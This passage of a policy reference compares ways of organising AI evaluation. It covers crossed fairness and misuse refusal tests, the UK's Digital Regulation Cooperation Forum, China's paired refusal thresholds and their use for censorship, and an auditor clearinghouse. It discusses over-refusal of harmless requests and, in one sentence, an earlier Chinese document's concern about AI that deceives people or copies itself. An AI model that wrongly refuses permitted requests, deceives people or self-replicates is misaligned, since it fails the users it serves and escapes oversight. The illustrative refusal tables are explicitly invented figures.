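Here are four of the 12 counts the misuse tester might return, with invented figures:

| Harmful requests refused, out of 430 | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| User gives job only | 413 (96%) | 387 (90%) |
| User gives job and group X | 411 (96%) | 344 (80%) |

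The model's refusal rate for harmful requests in Swahili is 10 percentage points lower when the user belongs to group X, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The fairness evaluator can calculate this without reading the prompts.

Other results would need more protection:

| Result | Fairness evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts and the model's replies | Cleared staff only | No |
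| Refusals by subject, such as a particular pathogen | Cleared staff only | No |
| Refusals by language and presentation | Yes | Once the developer has fixed the weakness |
| Harmless prompts and replies | Yes | Once testers stop using them |
| Rules for judging replies, and the judge's error rate in each language | Yes | Yes, with secret examples removed |

The fairness evaluator would still have to trust the misuse tester's translations. If the Swahili prompts were vaguer than the English ones, the model might refuse fewer of them for that reason alone. One member of the fairness evaluator's staff with security clearance could check a sample of the translations.

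Testers already use hidden questions for other purposes. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST evaluates models on blind datasets. CAISI, as part of NIST, could draw on that experience.

Developers' reluctance may be a bigger obstacle to sharing results than secrecy. A company might refuse AISI access if the results went to a regulator that could fine it. Britain's privacy and cybersecurity bodies faced a similar problem and addressed it by promising confidentiality. AI evaluators could agree to give the developer a set period to fix a gap before the regulator may use the result.

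Sharing is easier between bodies with the same job. The UK government has announced an agreement under which AISI and its Australian counterpart will exchange findings, develop testing practice together and possibly swap staff. That should improve tests of dangerous abilities, but both bodies test security, so the agreement doesn't involve anyone responsible for fairness.

In the United States, outsiders have sued federal agencies for information, amid criticism that the agencies reveal very little about how they test frontier models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Refusal counts by language would be among the easier results for the agencies to release.

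### Two divisions, or a duty to consult

A single agency could run the whole crossed test without a sharing agreement. Its director could leave most work to separate fairness and misuse divisions and give a small third team its own budget for tests that need both. This would limit the confusion about goals that Carrigan found in multiple-purpose agencies, while keeping coordination where it is most useful.

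The arrangement depends heavily on whoever is in charge. Kyle took bias out of the British institute's remit with a letter. A remit set in legislation would be harder to change, although the law protecting the Coast Guard's older duties did not settle the competition for staff and equipment. Parliament or Congress could also require the agency to publish its crossed results every year, so outsiders would notice if the results stopped.

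A law could require the misuse tester to send its test plan to the fairness evaluator, wait a fixed time for comments and explain in writing why it rejected any of them. This is Biber's "lobbyist" model. If the fairness evaluator could also block the plan, the arrangement would become his "regulator" model, with a greater risk of delay.

Testers may have a new model only briefly. Three weeks of consultation on each model would use up most of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. It would be more practical to consult once a year on the general design and apply that design to every model.

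### Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

British regulators have cooperated on technology for several years without such a duty. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the ICO and the communications regulator, Ofcom, formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the forum has no basis in statute, and the DRCF (2026) describes itself as voluntary.

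DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out how each regulator's existing rules apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and where those rules overlap. In its example, a shopping assistant could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety, competition and consumer law at once. A company planning such an assistant would otherwise have to work out from four sets of guidance how the rules apply and overlap.

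However, the paper covers only risks within the four regulators' mandates. Neither AISI nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission belongs to the forum, although the ICO covers part of fairness. If nobody's mandate includes comparing refusals of harmful requests between groups, better cooperation among the four will not change that.

Most of the DRCF's work on AI has been research, events and advice. Its AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that began in April 2024, helped 17 organisations, according to Burges Salmon. The DRCF has also received £800,000 to build an online library of digital regulation. That sum is a rough guide to the cost of modest cooperation, though a library doesn't require secure computers or security-cleared staff.

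The forum is now looking at AI risks more broadly. Its workplan for 2026/27 (DRCF, 2026) includes research on consumers' attitudes to those risks, a review of the measures for managing them and a shared research programme. DRCF's *Consumer interest and AI* covers how easily people can get redress for harm and whom they hold responsible, so a question about false refusals would fit there.

The four regulators have also started to evaluate AI together, but only the tools they use themselves. MLex's *UK digital regulators accelerate adoption of AI tools for enforcement, supervision* (2026) reports that they are testing shared frameworks for managing risks such as bias, false output and poor data security. The regulators could invite AISI and the equality commission to join one crossed test of a public model, which would show whether a voluntary forum can produce results as well as guidance.

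The forum's chair, Melanie Dawes, has acknowledged that problems can fall between regulators, according to Mondaq. Dawes said they wanted to "build up the muscle fibre of working together". Such cooperation may be enough where two regulators both want to act, but it is less likely to work when one must spend money on something its minister has told it to leave alone.

### China's paired thresholds

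China has written minimum scores for both harmful and harmless questions into a national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 hazards in five groups:

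- eight violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography;
- nine kinds of discriminatory content, including discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health;
- five commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy;
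- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services, such as medical information.

To test refusals, the developer prepares two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions that the model should refuse, and must cover the political and discrimination hazards. The second contains questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

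In a further test, on at least 1,000 questions about all 31 hazards, at least 90% of the answers must be free of them.

Pairing a minimum refusal rate for harmful requests with a maximum refusal rate for harmless ones is a good idea that other countries could copy. A model that refused everything would meet the first threshold but fail the second. If a misuse evaluator had to report both rates, developers would have less reason to block legitimate scientists.

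But the test does not compare groups or vary who is asking. Although the question banks must cover every language the service supports, the thresholds apply to each sample as a whole, so failures can be concentrated in one language or on one group. A bank of 500 questions may include as few as 20 on ethnic groups, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12. Since the model can wrongly refuse 15 questions and still pass, it could refuse all 12. Similarly, it could comply with every request for content that discriminates against women and still meet the 95% threshold.

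A better version would set a minimum for each language and subject. This would require much larger samples, because with 12 questions a single unlucky answer changes the score by 8 percentage points.

The standard also leaves out most of what this reference means by catastrophic risk. Its 31 hazards do not include help with biological weapons or malware. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, told developers to watch for both, and for AI that might deceive people or copy itself. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, points out that this clause was gone from the May 2024 draft of the national standard, and the final version lacks it too. Chinese authorities may address those dangers elsewhere, but this standard combines fairness with political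 control.

The list of hazards serves censorship directly. A developer can raise its score by making its model refuse political speech that would be lawful in many countries. The standard also calls for a library of blocked keywords, with at least 200 for each political hazard and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Bit Wise concludes from the 2024 draft that controlling political content is the main aim. The second question bank limits the censorship a little, because models must answer acceptable questions about China's system and history, but the authorities ultimately decide what is acceptable.

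A common standard gives great influence to whoever writes its list of hazards. Even a democratic government could use one to penalise answers it dislikes, in the name of fairness or security. Publishing the list and requiring the legislature to approve changes would make this harder.

According to Bit Wise, the standard is formally only a recommendation, but developers submit related documents when they apply to launch a service. They normally run the tests themselves, and the authorities then run their own. NetEase, which advises developers on compliance, suggests aiming for a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial regulators often want more than the official minimum.

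The refusal tests in that draft used plain questions and answers, with no attempt to trick the model. A newer project may go further. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting partners in July 2026 for a benchmark that covers fairness, privacy and robustness, among other things, and is meant to help curb prompts that get around safeguards. If its designers tried the same prompts in several languages and for different users, they would have part of a crossed test. If they scored fairness and robustness separately, they would leave the same gap that separate agencies do.

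### An independent clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists starts from a conflict of interest. Developers either test their own models or choose the companies that do, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Its proposal has four parts:

1. Congress creates a clearinghouse through which the government oversees AI auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors who meet minimum standards.
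3. Developers who opt in pay fees that support the auditors, including new firms.
4. The clearinghouse decides which auditor examines which developer.

The federation compares this to financial auditing, where an independent board accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts. It also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise, so private auditors will have to do more of the technical work. This is a problem for the proposal, because a federal clearinghouse would face some of the same political pressure.

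The proposal could help reduce the separation because it draws on two professions. The federation traces AI auditing to both earlier work on algorithmic auditing and research on the dangers of frontier models. A clearinghouse could put people from each on the same audit. If it instead sent a fairness auditor one month and a misuse auditor the next, the two evaluations would remain separate. It could prevent this by requiring a crossed test for accreditation.

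Accreditation rules can also unintentionally favour one side. Tech Policy Press published a rival plan for a fund run by an independent non-profit, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. Its suggested criteria for assessors include strong internal security and a record in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). These make sense for assessors who handle dangerous information, but a small group that specialises in hiring discrimination might meet neither.

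The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for independent AI assessment. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. An opt-in clearinghouse is vulnerable to the second problem if developers threaten to leave after a harsh audit. Government buyers could reduce that risk by purchasing only from developers who stay in.

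Assigning auditors neutrally would not keep them out of politics either. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on catastrophic risk. Fairness auditors could expect complaints about "woke AI". A clearinghouse that employed both kinds of auditor might face criticism from more sides than a specialised agency would, but it could replace a distrusted auditor without closing the whole programme.

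Congress could try the idea on a small scale first. For a year, an auditor chosen by the developer and one assigned at random could both run the 24-cell test on the same models. If the assigned auditors regularly found gaps that the chosen ones missed or played down, that would be good evidence for neutral assignment. If both found the same gaps, the improvement would have come from the test, which existing agencies could adopt without waiting for a clearinghouse.
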